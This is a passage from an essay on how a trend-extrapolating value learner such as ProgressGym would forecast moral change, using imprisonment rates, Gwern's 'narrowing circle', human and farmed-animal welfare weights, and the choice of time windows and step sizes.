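By Fair and Walmsley's count, the number of prisoners has grown by 27 per cent since about 2000 and the world's population by 31 per cent, so the number of prisoners per head has fallen by about 3 per cent. A learner would forecast more imprisonment if it extrapolated the total, and slightly less if it extrapolated the rate.

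The world imprisonment rate changed little, but some countries' rates rose sharply while others' fell sharply. El Salvador's rate went from 132 per 100,000 in 2000 to about 1,086 in 2022, and Brazil's from 132 to 390. Over roughly the same period, Kazakhstan's fell from 520 to 184 and South Africa's from 394 to 258. Europe's prison population shrank by 26 per cent, but only because Russia's fell by 59 per cent. In the rest of Europe it grew by 12 per cent. It is hard to identify a single human attitude to punishment from these figures, or a direction in which it is moving.

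### Prisons and mental hospitals

*From the Asylum to the Prison* (2006), by the American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, adds patients in mental hospitals to prison inmates to measure the share of the population confined in either institution. In this combined series, which runs from 1928 to 2000, the prison boom of the late twentieth century barely brings the confinement rate back to its mid-century level.

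By a rough calculation, the American imprisonment rate more than tripled between 1955 and 2023, but the combined rate for prisons and state and county mental hospitals fell by about a sixth. In 1955 these hospitals held about 559,000 patients, or close to 337 for every 100,000 residents. The imprisonment rate that year was 112, for a combined rate of about 449. The hospitals now hold fewer than 40,000 people, which adds only about a dozen to the 2023 imprisonment rate of 360. The combined rate dropped to a deep low around 1980, then rose again, but even at the peak of imprisonment in 2007 it was only modestly above its 1955 level.

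Harcourt's own figures differ from these because he counted only adults and included more kinds of hospital. The main objection to counting hospital patients together with prisoners is that the patients were not being punished. They were also older than prisoners, many more of them were women, and some had entered hospital by choice. A measure of how harshly a society treats wrongdoers should therefore exclude them.

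For the caged hens, however, the prison series was useful only as a sign of how readily people accept confinement. Locked hospital wards seem just as relevant to that as cells, so Harcourt's series is better. A designer who uses it will no longer find most of the long rise that seemed to favour the cages.

### The narrowing circle

The objections so far concern how to measure groups that everyone agrees to include in the record. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks which groups have dropped out of it. Gwern argues that supporters of the expanding circle count a group's gain in moral standing as progress, but when a group loses standing, they say it never deserved any, often by claiming that it does not exist. The record can then show only growth, even if some groups have lost standing.

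Gwern's main example is the gods, who were near the centre of moral life in the ancient world. Greek cities consulted oracles on affairs of state, and people filled the temple at Delphi with gifts. If a messenger reported that he had met the god Pan on the road and that Pan was angry about neglected sacrifices, the city would take steps to put this right. Modern Western societies give such beings almost nothing, which an ancient Greek would see as a huge gap in their moral circle.

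Some animals lost standing along with the gods. Gwern asks whether snakes, once sacred in many places, are better off as ordinary animals in a supposedly wider moral circle, and what would happen to India's cows if India gave up Hinduism. Medieval courts put rats and insects on trial and sometimes acquitted them, which showed a strange kind of respect by treating the animals as able to have a legal case.

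The dead have lost a great deal too. William of Wykeham, the Bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. Gwern quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, as saying that it now has one chaplain and no clerks, and says two prayers a year for its founder. English common law came to limit how long anyone could control property after death. People also dug up Egyptian mummies by the thousand and ground some into paint.

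The treatment of infants and fetuses has not moved in a single direction. Rome's early law code, the Twelve Tables, ordered fathers to kill badly deformed newborns. Imperial Rome later banned infanticide, though the Christian writer Tertullian complained that people broke this law with impunity. The early Church also forbade infanticide. Over the centuries many Christians hardened their views on abortion, but many countries now permit it. Gwern thinks this history looks more like a cycle or a random walk than a trend.

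Judicial torture has come and gone in a similar way. Parts of northern Europe used little of it before Roman rule and more under the Romans. They turned to juries and fines afterwards, brought torture back when they revived Roman law, and later gave it up again. Gwern doubts that modern imprisonment is much of an improvement on measured doses of pain such as flogging, where an official could count the lashes. Gwern cites an estimate that at least 50,000 American men were in solitary confinement on any given day, and a Justice Department estimate of 216,000 victims of sexual abuse in detention in 2008.

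Gwern is less sure about future generations. Public debt and the use of nonrenewable resources might show disregard for descendants, but economic growth may leave them richer. Gwern concludes that the evidence is too poor to say whether concern for them has grown or shrunk, and suggests that "shifting circle" may be a better name for the whole pattern.

### Changed beliefs and changed values

A defender of the expanding circle can answer that people stopped honouring the gods because they stopped believing in them, which would be a change of factual belief and not a loss of concern for anyone. Gwern anticipates this reply and quotes C. S. Lewis on witches. Lewis says the reason we do not execute witches is that we do not think there are any. If we believed that some of our neighbours were killing people with powers from the devil, we would want them punished, as our ancestors did. In the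 same way, a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks his house has no mice has not become kinder to mice.

This seems largely right about why people abandoned the oracles. But a defender who uses this explanation must also apply it to the gains. The end of witch trials then no longer counts as an expansion of the circle. Gwern suspects the same is true of treason, for which the United States has executed nobody in decades. The country is now so secure that a traitor can do it little harm, and it might be less merciful under a serious threat. Some support for slavery also rested on false beliefs about the people enslaved. A historical series doesn't show which changes came from new factual beliefs, and excluding them all would exclude some of the best evidence for an expanding circle along with some of the counterexamples.

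Changed belief doesn't explain all of the losses either. Gwern points out that most people are still religious, and that few of them act as if their gods' wishes were urgent. The biblical Acts of the Apostles tells of a couple who sold a property for the Church, kept back part of the price, and fell dead. Christians stopped sharing all their wealth while they still believed in God. Wykeham's case is mixed. A fellow who doesn't believe in purgatory has no reason to think the prayers will help Wykeham, but might still think the college should keep its side of the bargain.

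Gwern offers two readings of abortion. If a fetus is a human being, the millions of abortions each year would cancel centuries of progress. If it is not, people have changed their minds about a fact, and the moral circle has not expanded. Gwern omits a third reading, probably the most common in modern debates, in which people agree on the biology of a fetus but disagree about how much it matters morally. A change in the law would then reflect a real change in values, but whether it narrowed the circle would depend on how much a fetus matters.

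A defender of the expanding circle can reply that wealth and technology raised the number of farmed animals killed without any loss of concern for them. Chickens may have been outside the circle all along, in which case slaughter could grow tenfold while concern stayed at zero. This is probably the most convincing defence against the slaughter figures. By the same reasoning, though, a fall in slaughter would not be evidence of rising concern, because cheap artificial meat could end slaughter even in a society that cared nothing for animals.

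Neither reply works well for prisoners. People still believe that prisoners exist, and reformers spent much of the nineteenth century arguing about their welfare, so it is hard to say that they were always outside the circle. A defender might instead say that punishments have become milder, even though more people undergo them. A convict flogged or hanged in 1750 was arguably treated worse than most prisoners are today. The imprisonment rate can't settle this because it doesn't measure how prisoners are treated.

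### Attitudes or conduct?

Most of these disputes are about what counts as evidence of someone's values. Economists often prefer conduct, because people can easily profess values they don't act on. A 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral circle, gives them some support. In it, 47 per cent of American adults agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses. Only a small fraction of Americans are vegetarian, so most of those who agreed must have been eating meat from slaughterhouses. Either they had not thought the question through, or they wanted a rule for everyone that they would not follow alone.

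Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the institute, nevertheless argues that attitudes predict the future better than present conduct does. A good reason to take this seriously is that conduct depends heavily on prices, habits and the available technology, all of which can change a great deal in a century. A person who dislikes cages but buys the cheapest eggs may switch to cage-free eggs once they cost the same, while someone who sees nothing wrong with cages will have no such reason to switch.

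The ideals people profess sometimes predict later moral change better than their conduct does, but not always. According to Gwern, Thomas Jefferson could see that slavery was on its way out and condemned it, but kept his own slaves. In 1800, his writings would have been a better guide to American law in 1870 than the way he lived. By contrast, Christians have professed to revere the story of the couple in Acts for nearly two thousand years, yet no Christian society has adopted the rule it seems to teach. We remember Jefferson's words partly because slavery was later abolished, so a fair test would also have to include the many ideals that people professed and never acted on.

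Gwern makes the test harder by asking why people who can already see where morality is heading haven't moved there. An investor who knows that a share price will rise tomorrow buys today, and the price rises at once. Moral opinion may adjust more slowly than a market, because older people are set in their ways or because change would require people to give something up. If so, a gap between attitudes and conduct could help predict change. But a gap can also last indefinitely, as it has with the sharing of wealth.

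Gwern does accept one long trend, and it depends on the same choice of measure. In an appendix to the essay, Gwern defends the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argued in 1989 that liberal democracy had no serious rival left as an ideal. The appendix cites Tunisia and Egypt as countries that had recently gained more representative government. But Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021. These are reversals if we count democratic governments, but neither counts against the trend on Gwern's test, which is whether any rival system wins wide admiration.

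Laws fall somewhere between attitudes and conduct. They demand more of people than a poll does, because people must obey them, but they also let citizens commit together to something few would do alone. In 2018, about 63 per cent of California's voters approved a ban on the sale of eggs from caged hens, when most American hens lived in cages. Polls about cages would have been a good guide to that result, and a much better one than sales figures.

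ProgressGym favors attitudes and laws over behavior because it trains its models on books and legal documents, which record what people professed and enacted better than what they did. That is probably the right emphasis for predicting whether caging hens will be legal in 2100, since the answer depends on what voters and legislators will accept, and the number of animals slaughtered is little evidence of that. If the learner also had to forecast how many hens people will keep, shoppers' purchases would be a better guide. The learner could predict more hens and no cages without contradiction.

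## Weighting one moral domain against another

A learner can forecast each moral domain separately, but a designer who wants one overall direction for moral change has to combine them. If legal equality has improved since 1961 while the treatment of animals has got worse, the combined trend could rise or fall depending on how much weight each domain gets.

### A weighted sum and its threshold

The simplest way to combine domains is to multiply the change in each one by its domain weight and add up the results:

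*D* = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + … + *w*ₙΔₙ

Here Δ₁ is the change in domain 1 over the chosen years, *w*₁ is that domain's weight, and *D* is the combined change. The designer first has to set the sign of each series so that a positive Δ always means improvement. For prisons, the designer has to decide whether a lower imprisonment rate is an improvement.

Suppose domain 1 has improved and domain 2 has got worse. Only the ratio of the weights affects the sign of *D*, so we can set *w*₁ to 1. *D* is then zero when

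*w*₂ = Δ₁ ÷ |Δ₂|.

The combined trend rises if *w*₂ is below this threshold and falls if it is above. With changes of +6 and −2, for example, the threshold is 3. Better data on the two series would make the threshold more precise, but they wouldn't show whether *w*₂ should be above or below it.

### Human and animal welfare since 1961

Kyle Fish, who later worked on the welfare of AI systems at Anthropic, made a rough estimate of total human and farmed animal welfare from 1961 to 2021. For each species, he multiplied three numbers:

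- The population is the number alive at one time.
- The welfare range is the gap between the best and worst states that a member of the species can experience, with the human range set to 1.
- The position is where the average member falls within that range, from −1 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

Fish assumed the human position rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over the period. He gave chickens a welfare range of 0.332 and a constant position of −0.5. In the weighted sum, the welfare range is the weight, and Δ is the change in the product of population and position.

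About 3.1 billion people were alive in 1961 and 7.9 billion in 2021. Human welfare therefore rose from 3.1 × 0.4 = 1.24 to 7.9 × 0.6 = 4.74, a gain of 3.50, where one unit is the welfare of a billion people at the top of the scale. Population growth would have produced more than half of this gain (1.92) even if the average person's life had not improved.

For chickens, we need the number alive at one time, which is much lower than the number slaughtered in a year because most chickens raised for meat live only about six weeks. Waltner-Toews (2017), in *Zoonoses, One Health and complexity*, cites an FAO figure of about 4 billion for 1961. *Awareness Campaigns* (2025), a page on the hobby website Bitchin' Chickens, cites an FAO figure of 25.8 billion for 2021. Population times position therefore fell from −2.0 to −12.9, a change of −10.9.

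The threshold weight is 3.50 ÷ 10.9 = 0.321. Fish's weight of 0.332 is just above it, so the total falls slightly. Cutting the chicken weight by a little over 3 per cent would make the total rise.

Other counts of chickens give different thresholds. *How many chickens are in the world?*, by the animal charity The Humane League, cites an FAO figure of over 33 billion for 2020. *Global Poultry Feed Protein Sources* (Qadeer, 2026) adds up FAO data for all countries and gets 31.3 billion for 2020 and 31.4 billion for 2022, though it may count some birds twice. The number of chickens did not fall by 7 billion between 2020 and 2021, so the gap must come from data revisions or different ways of adding up the data. Fish's count of more than four chickens per person fits the higher figures.

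Farmed fish and shrimp make a larger difference, but their numbers are much less certain. People outnumbered both in 1961, by Fish's estimate, but by 2021 the fish and shrimp outnumbered people more than tenfold. Fish gave most farmed fish a range of 0.056 and a position of −0.44, and shrimp a range of 0.031 and a position of −0.4. If farms held 100 billion fish and 200 billion shrimp in 2021, and we ignore the few they held in 1961, the fish subtract roughly 2.46 from the total and the shrimp roughly 2.48.

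| Animals alive in 2021 | Change for people | Change for animals | Net change | Factor by which animal weights must shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.8 billion chickens | +3.50 | −3.62 | −0.12 | 1.03 |
| 31.3 billion chickens | +3.50 | −4.53 | −1.03 | 1.3 |
| 33 billion chickens | +3.50 | −4.81 | −1.31 | 1.4 |
| 25.8 billion chickens, plus fish and shrimp | +3.50 | −8.56 | −5.06 | 2.4 |
| 33 billion chickens, plus fish and shrimp | +3.50 | −9.76 | −6.26 | 2.8 |

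The last two rows assume that all the animal weights shrink together. Cutting only the chicken weight, even to zero, would not be enough in those rows, because the losses for fish and shrimp alone exceed the human gain. If the numbers of fish and shrimp were halved and there were 25.8 billion chickens, dividing the chicken weight by about 3.5 would be enough. The threshold for one domain therefore depends on the weights of all the others.

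Fish acknowledged that he used single best guesses without ranges of uncertainty and left out insects and wild animals, though he thought including them could reverse the result. He also kept animals' positions constant, although factory farming spread during the period and probably made the average animal worse off. Correcting this would make the decline steeper. If chickens' average position had been 0 in 1961 instead of −0.5, for example, their loss in the first row would be 4.28 and the factor would rise from 1.03 to 1.2.

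Even the sign of an animal's position is uncertain. *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* (2024) estimates the welfare of chickens and shrimp under two sets of guesses about how bad different pains are. In the first set, the worst pain is 100,000 times as bad as a healthy life is good, and in the second, about 99 times. Hens in conventional cages have negative lives under both sets. Farmed shrimp have terrible lives under the first but slightly positive ones under the second, with a position of about 0.04. With their weight unchanged, the 200 billion shrimp would then add about 0.25 to the total instead of subtracting 2.48.

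### Where the animal weights come from

The figure of 0.332 comes from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which estimated welfare ranges for 11 farmed species. Nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pain directly, so the researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as guiding decisions or helping an animal learn. They listed about a hundred traits that might indicate stronger or weaker feelings, searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species, and combined the findings in several statistical models. They adjusted the results for the chance that a species is not conscious and for possible differences in how fast animals experience time.

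For chickens, the middle estimate is 0.332, but the 5th percentile is 0.002 and the 95th is 0.869. Counting 25.8 billion chickens and no other animals, the net change since 1961 would be about +3.5 at the 5th percentile and −6.0 at the 95th. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) thinks many people in the effective altruism community trust them too much.

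A chicken weight of 0.332 measures the strength of a chicken's feelings relative to a person's at one moment. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer than chickens. An animal with a range of 0.5 and a lifespan of ten years would have a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a person who lives to eighty.

One weakness of the method is that it mostly scores a trait as present or absent. Parental care counts as present in both chickens and humans, though it differs between them. The researchers accept this criticism but say they know of no way to measure such differences without introducing a bias towards humans.

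The estimates also assume hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. People who also value friendship, knowledge or achievement for their own sake may think humans have more to gain or lose. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal weights by about two thirds, but not by much more. A cut of that size would make the total rise in every row of the table, so a disagreement about what makes a life good can reverse the trend.

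### Who sets the weights?

Jeff Kaufman's *Weighing Animal Worth* (2023) makes a similar objection to Fish's analysis. Kaufman redrew Fish's chart and found that total welfare stayed roughly flat when he divided the animal weights by three and rose when he divided them by ten. He considers both adjustments small compared with the uncertainty in the weights.

Kaufman also suspects that the weights are biased by who studies the question. People rarely study the moral weight of animals in depth unless they already care about animals more than most people. Even a junior researcher with average views would work among colleagues who value animals highly. Kaufman predicts that a research group not selected in this way would arrive at much lower weights. He sees less of a problem when people use the weights only to choose between ways of helping animals, since everyone involved starts from a similar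 view.

Two people from Rethink Priorities replied to Kaufman. Its co-chief executive said he had first valued a year of human life at 100 to 1,000 chicken years, then moved to about three after reading the research, which surprised him. Bob Fischer, who worked on the estimates, pointed out that he had written a book criticising arguments for veganism. He thinks it is hard to get very low weights for animals if one accepts hedonism. Their accounts are evidence against the simplest version of Kaufman's suspicion, but as the organisation's own staff they are not the independent group he had in mind.

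Another reader mentioned two informal surveys whose median answers equated one human with about 500 and about 1,000 chickens. It is unclear whether people compared whole lives or equal amounts of time. If they compared equal amounts of time, the chicken weight would be 0.002 or 0.001, far below the threshold of 0.321. If they compared whole lives, the weight per year would be higher, perhaps 0.01 to 0.02, but the total would still rise with chickens alone.

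Fish replied that people's first intuitions about trade-offs between species are probably biased and make a poor default. He thought critics should address the merits of the estimates instead of guessing at the researchers' prior views. He also said that a summary of his conclusion overstated his certainty, since he had claimed only that global welfare "may" be negative and declining.

Fish is right that the popularity of a weight doesn't make it correct. Most people also benefit from cheap meat and eggs, so they are hardly neutral. But Kaufman needs only a weaker claim, that reasonable people could choose weights on either side of the threshold. His calculation supports that claim, whichever group is more biased.

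### Welfare and moral concern

Fish's analysis measures how well humans and animals fare, not how much people care about them. Vaccines and better harvests can raise human welfare without any wider concern for strangers. A total of human and animal welfare may help us judge the state of the world, but it is weak evidence of where people's values are heading.

A learner that infers values from conduct may give chickens less weight the worse people treat them, so that treatment counts less in the combined trend. If people keep buying eggs from caged hens, for example, the learner may conclude that they give hens almost no weight. The growth in the number of chickens then has almost no effect on the combined trend, which rises because humans are better off.

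A designer could prevent this by fixing the chicken weight at 0.332. The combined trend would then fall, but a trend-following value learner might continue the decline and aim at values that allow more suffering. Fish, by contrast, thought locking in the present trend might be a moral catastrophe, and he worried about digital systems that learn from humanity's neglect of other beings. He noted that such systems might really be aligned with human values. A learner can treat the decline as a warning only if it has a moral standard that doesn't come from the trend.

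### Hidden weights

Some ways of combining series can look neutral because they have no explicit weights. One common method standardises each series by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values are spread. This puts polls and prison rates on the same scale, but it discards the size of the change. Suppose a series rises in a straight line through three dates, with values *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. Its standard deviation is about 0.82*d*, so its standardised rise is about 2.4, whatever the value of *d*. A poll that rose from 50 to 51 to 52 per cent would therefore count as much as a tenfold increase in slaughter that also followed a straight line.

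A questionnaire contains hidden weights too. If it has twelve questions about equality between people, two about animals and one about prisons, a simple average gives equality 80 per cent of the weight. Suppose each equality score rises by 0.1, each animal score falls by 0.5 and the prison score stays the same. The total rises by 0.2. If the designer had included one more animal question with the same result, the total would have fallen by 0.3.

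Imprisonment counts for very little if each change is weighted by the number of people it affects, although that method sounds fairer. Between 1972 and 2007, the US imprisonment rate rose by 413 per 100,000 residents, or about 0.4 per cent of the population. Giving women the vote affected about half of all adults, so it would count more than a hundred times as much. A designer could adjust for how badly each person is affected, but would then have to decide how many lost votes equal a year in prison. If animals count on the same terms as people, chickens would have the largest influence because they outnumber people.

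The weights are implicit in the formula for cosine similarity, which ProgressGym uses. Suppose one of ProgressGym's 19 numbers measured concern for animals, and the target value for every number was 1. A learner that matched the target on the other 18 but had a 0 for animals would get a similarity of √(18/19), or about 0.97. Complete indifference to animals would lower its score by less than 3 per cent of the maximum.

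### Weights from opinion or history

A designer who doesn't want to choose the weights could ask people how much each domain matters today. This would be open and fairly democratic, and it would still let values change within each domain. But it would fix the weights at today's values, and the weights can decide the overall direction. Suppose the survey gave chickens a weight of 0.002. With 25.8 billion chickens and no other animals, the chickens' loss would have to be about 160 times larger before the combined trend fell. Citizens of Archimedes' Syracuse would presumably have given little weight to how they treated slaves. A learner using their weights could have recorded every change in that treatment accurately, but those changes would have had little effect on its combined trend.

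Weights might also change over time, so the designer could extrapolate them from history. That requires a series for the weights, with its own measure, window and pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that people gave chickens a weight of 0.001 in 1961 and 0.002 in 2021. These two values fit a constant increase and a constant doubling time equally well. The weight would take about 19,000 years to reach the threshold of 0.321 if it kept rising by 0.001 every 60 years, but about 440 years if it kept doubling every 60 years.

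More evidence about the weights wouldn't remove the problem. Polls, spending and laws could all be used to measure how much people cared about chickens at different dates, but the measures might conflict, as they do for concern about animals in general. The designer would then need another set of weights to combine them. At some point the designer has to choose weights, either directly or by adopting a method that determines them.

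### Waiting for every domain to agree

One way to avoid weights is to accept a direction only when every domain moves that way. If every Δ is positive, then *D* is positive for any set of positive weights. If some Δs are positive and others are negative, the sign of *D* depends on the weights. The advantage of this rule is that its results hold however much each domain counts, so people who disagree about the value of chickens could all accept them.

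The rule's drawback is that it often gives no answer. If the designer counts inclusion, animal slaughter and US imprisonment, the rule can't determine whether values improved between 1961 and 2021, because inclusion advanced while slaughter and imprisonment rose. Agreement also becomes rarer as the list of domains grows. If each domain were equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the others, three domains would all move in the same direction a quarter of the time, and ten would do so once in 512 times.

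A designer could loosen the rule by considering only a range of reasonable weights. For chickens, Rethink Priorities' range from 0.002 to 0.869 contains the threshold, so the rule would still give no answer. With a maximum weight of 0.1, the combined trend for people and chickens would clearly rise. But the designer would have to defend that maximum against people who think a chicken's suffering matters more.

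The choice of domains can also decide the result. Laws against caging hens have spread while the number of chickens alive has multiplied. If the designer includes only the laws, the trend points away from cages. If the designer also includes the number of farmed chickens and treats its growth as a change for the worse, the rule gives no direction for the treatment of hens.

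## Choosing the time window

A designer who cares about only one domain needs no domain weights, but still has to choose which years the learner uses. For American imprisonment, that choice can determine whether the learner forecasts mass confinement or empty prisons.

### One series, four forecasts

Suppose the learner extends the imprisonment rate by fitting a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps from the data. The obvious places to divide the series are 1972, just before the long rise, and 2007, when the rate peaked at 506 per 100,000 residents.

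The yearly rates up to 2001 come from *Federal and State Prisoners by Jurisdiction and Sex*, and those from 2013 onwards come from Mueller and Kluckow. *Prisoners in 2011* (Carson and Sabol, 2012) gives 500 for 2010 and 492 for 2011, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2014) gives 480 for 2012. Straight lines between the known figures fill the seven remaining years. The last column of the table uses a cruder method, which joins only the first and last years of the window. Forecasts are rounded to the nearest ten.

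| Years used | Slope per year | Forecast for 2050 | Forecast from first and last years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–1972 | +0.03 | 110 | 120 |
| 1972–2007 | +14.1 | 1,150 | 1,010 |
| 2007–2023 | −10.7 | 70 | 110 |
| 1925–2023 | +4.7 | 590 | 440 |

At the forecast rate of 1,150 per 100,000, about one in 87 residents, counting children, would be in prison. Mississippi, the state with the highest rate in 2023, had 652. A rate of 1,150 is possible, since El Salvador's has risen well above that since 2022. The forecast is absurd because the same line gives about 770 for 2023, more than twice the actual rate of 360.

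The line through the years of decline fails later. It forecasts 70 prisoners per 100,000 residents for 2050, which would be the lowest rate since the series began but is conceivable. The line then reaches zero in about 2056, and its forecast for 2100, the year whose egg farms the learner has to judge, is about minus 470.

The line through the earliest window fits the intervening years badly, even though its forecast of 110 looks reasonable. It gives 109 for 2007, when the actual rate was 506. The line through the whole series avoids these extremes but fits no part of the record well. It gives 1 for 1925, 221 for 1972 and 460 for 2023, when the actual rates were 79, 93 and 360. Using all the data blends a plateau, a boom and a decline into a moderate rise that occurred in none of the three periods, instead of averaging out the errors of the shorter windows.

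Smaller changes to the window also change the forecast. If the last window starts in 2013 instead of 2007, the slope steepens to −14.5 a year and the forecast for 2050 is about −50. If it starts in 2021, the slope is +5 a year and the forecast is 495, close to the all-time peak. Extending percentage changes instead of absolute ones would prevent negative forecasts, but continuing the 1972 to 2007 growth rate to 2050 gives a forecast of about 4 per cent of the population in prison.

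### A constant that did not last

In *A Theory of the Stability of Punishment*, Blumstein and Cohen (1973) examined the American imprisonment rate from 1930 to 1970 and concluded that it showed a regularity. The rate averaged 110.2 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 8.9, or about 8 per cent of the average. When they left out 1938 to 1945, years they thought the Depression and the war had disturbed, the standard deviation fell to 5.9. This steadiness was more striking because the country's population had grown by more than half between 1930 and 1970.

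Blumstein and Cohen also had Norwegian figures for the 85 years from 1880 to 1964. Norway's rate averaged 52.5 with a standard deviation of 8.2, so it was lower than the American rate and about twice as variable relative to its average. They still judged it clearly stable.

Their explanation started from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that a certain level of crime is normal in a healthy society because punishing it reaffirms shared values. Blumstein and Cohen argued that what stays level is the amount of punishment, not the amount of crime. They imagined lining up everyone's behaviour along a scale from very moralistic to severely criminal, with a threshold *B* above which society punishes. Total punishment is then

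*P* = ∫ *g*(*x*) *C*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all behaviour *x* above *B*.

Here *f*(*x*) is how common the behaviour is, *C*(*x*) is the chance of arrest and conviction, and *g*(*x*) is the severity of the sentence. If people start to behave worse, *f* shifts and *P* rises. Society can lower *P* again by raising the threshold, convicting fewer people or shortening sentences. If people behave better, society starts to punish things it used to ignore. Blumstein and Cohen suggested that prisons cost money and that branding too many people as criminals threatens social stability. They thought a constant *P* emerged from many small conflicts among police, courts, legislators and others, without anyone having to aim for it.

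As evidence of the adjustment, Blumstein and Cohen compared arrests in 1960 and 1970. Reports of serious crime rose by 176 per cent, but arrests rose by only 31 per cent. Arrests fell for most of a group of lesser offences that included gambling, drunkenness and vagrancy, where the police had the most discretion over whether to make an arrest. Drug arrests were the exception, rising by about 740 per cent. Blumstein and Cohen explained this as a delay, since drug use had spread faster than the rules could adapt, and noted that Congress had already reduced the penalty for possessing marijuana. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a fall in arrests counts as support and a rise can be explained as an adjustment that has yet to come.

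Blumstein and Cohen give no numerical forecast. They claim that punishment stays fairly constant in a given society "during a relatively stable period", and they call for tests in other countries and on other kinds of punishment. They conjecture that if crime fell in the 1970s, punishment would dip and then return to its normal level as the rules became stricter. If crime kept rising, they expected growing pressure to legalise victimless offences. They noticed that officials in early 1973 were calling for life sentences and mandatory minimums for drug trafficking, but took this as a possible sign of a return to normal.

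The rate had already started to climb. In 1978 it passed 131.5, the highest value in their data, and by 2007 it was more than 44 of their standard deviations above their average. A defender may be able to save the theory by replying that it did not apply once the stable period had ended. This does not help a learner, which would need to know in advance whether that period was going to continue.

Their window contributed to the mistake, though it isn't clear that a different one would have prevented it. The official series begins in 1925, and the rate rose from 79 to 98 in the five years before their window starts. They also noticed a "distinct downward trend" after 1961. Extending that decline would have put the rate at zero in about 2006, the year before it actually peaked. They mentioned mental hospitals as another form of confinement but left them out of their test, so they missed the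 fall in hospital populations that Harcourt's combined series records.

Eight years later, *Crime and Punishment Reconsidered* (1981) analysed several series of imprisonment and prison admission rates and found no support for the stability hypothesis. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prisoners 1925-81* (1982) described the general trend in prison numbers as "one of upward growth", about half of it due to population growth. Adding five years at the start and eleven at the end was enough to change the description from a constant to a rise.

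### Moral words in English books

Imprisonment is conduct, and changes in it might be due more to crime and politics than to moral ideas. The second case is about language. In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) measured how often moral words appeared in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They used the Google Books collection, which contains about half a trillion English words, mostly from books in university libraries.

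They tracked 304 words and word stems in six sets. One set covers general moral language, such as "good", "evil" and "wrong". The other five each cover one kind of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. They scored each word's relative frequency in each year as a percentage of its highest yearly value, then averaged the scores in each set, so a common word counts no more than a rare one.

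General moral words declined steeply from 1900 to around 1980, then rebounded just as steeply. Purity words followed almost the same path. Harm words declined gradually until about 1960, apart from brief rises around the two world wars, and rose sharply from about 1980. Group words rose fairly steadily throughout. Authority words fell until about 1950, rose to a peak in the late 1960s and fell again. The fairness words didn't correlate well enough to form a reliable set.

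A straight line can fit such a record closely and still slope in the opposite direction to the most recent trend. For general moral words, a downward line accounts for 84 per cent of the variation over the 108 years, though the words had been getting more common for over a quarter of a century when the data stop. Wheeler and colleagues note that an earlier study by Kesebir and Kesebir found a decline in virtue words in American books but did not identify the rebound, and they criticise it for concentrating on steady rises and falls. For harm words, the line is nearly flat and accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. A learner that used the whole century would conclude that concern about harm had hardly changed, while one that started from 1980 would see it growing quickly.

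These series measure how much people wrote about a subject, not what they thought of it. The surge in authority words came mostly from words such as "rebel", "dissent" and "disobey", and a book that uses them may be for rebellion or against it. In the group set, the positive words, which include "family" and "nation", rose overall until about 1970 and then slipped, while negative words like "enemy" and "foreign" started to rise steeply in the mid-1960s.

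The collection has also come to include more scientific books, and books may reflect events up to ten years late. Wheeler and colleagues tentatively connect the turn around 1980 with the conservative revival under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, but warn that such explanations need great care. I trust the turning point more than the explanation because the turn appears across large sets of words, though it is less certain that values themselves turned.

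### How long should a step be?

After choosing the window, a designer has to divide it into steps. ProgressGym covers nine centuries in steps of one century, which gives it nine observations per question. This suits slow changes but can miss a swing that lasts fifty years.

Suppose an index of concern stays at 10 for centuries, apart from one fifty-year episode in which it rises steadily to 30 and returns to 10. If the whole episode falls within one century, that century's average is 15. If the peak falls exactly at the turn of a century, the averages on either side are both 12.5. In either case, a learner could not recover from the averages that the index had tripled and fallen back. Century averages would also hide the turn in general moral words and the rise and fall of authority words between 1950 and 1980.

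Taking single years at long intervals doesn't help much. The American imprisonment rate was 79 in 1925, 111 in 1975 and 360 in 2023. It peaked at 506 between the last two dates and then fell for over a decade, but those three years alone make it look as if the rate was rising faster and faster.

An incomplete final century can also distort a forecast. ProgressGym's texts stop in 2022, so its twenty-first century covers little more than two decades. If the texts are spread evenly over each period, the midpoint is about 1950 for the twentieth century and about 2011 for the twenty-first, so the last step covers about 61 years instead of 100. If a quantity has risen by exactly one unit a year, it rises by 100 in the last full step but only 61 in the incomplete one. A learner that continues this change of slope will expect each later step to be 39 lower than the one before, so it will forecast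 a rise of 22 and then a fall of 17, even though the quantity has always risen at the same rate.

Short steps have the opposite weakness of giving too much weight to brief changes. The imprisonment rate dropped by 62 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. A learner with one-year steps that extended that drop would have forecast zero prisoners within six years. A yearly learner must also take a hundred steps to forecast a century ahead, so any error in the last yearly change grows a hundredfold.

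### Old data and recent data

The case for a long window is that short swings average out. If each yearly figure contains independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the standard error of a fitted slope over *n* years is

*σ* × √(12 ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)).

With noise of 10, ten years of data give a standard error of about 1.1 a year in the estimated trend, and fifty years give about 0.1. Over a 27-year forecast, these become errors of around 30 and 3. A long window also makes a learner less likely to be misled by wars, pandemics and passing panics. A learner with data only from 1939 to 1945 would have seen the American imprisonment rate fall from 137 to 98, largely because the army had taken many of the young men who might otherwise have been in prison.

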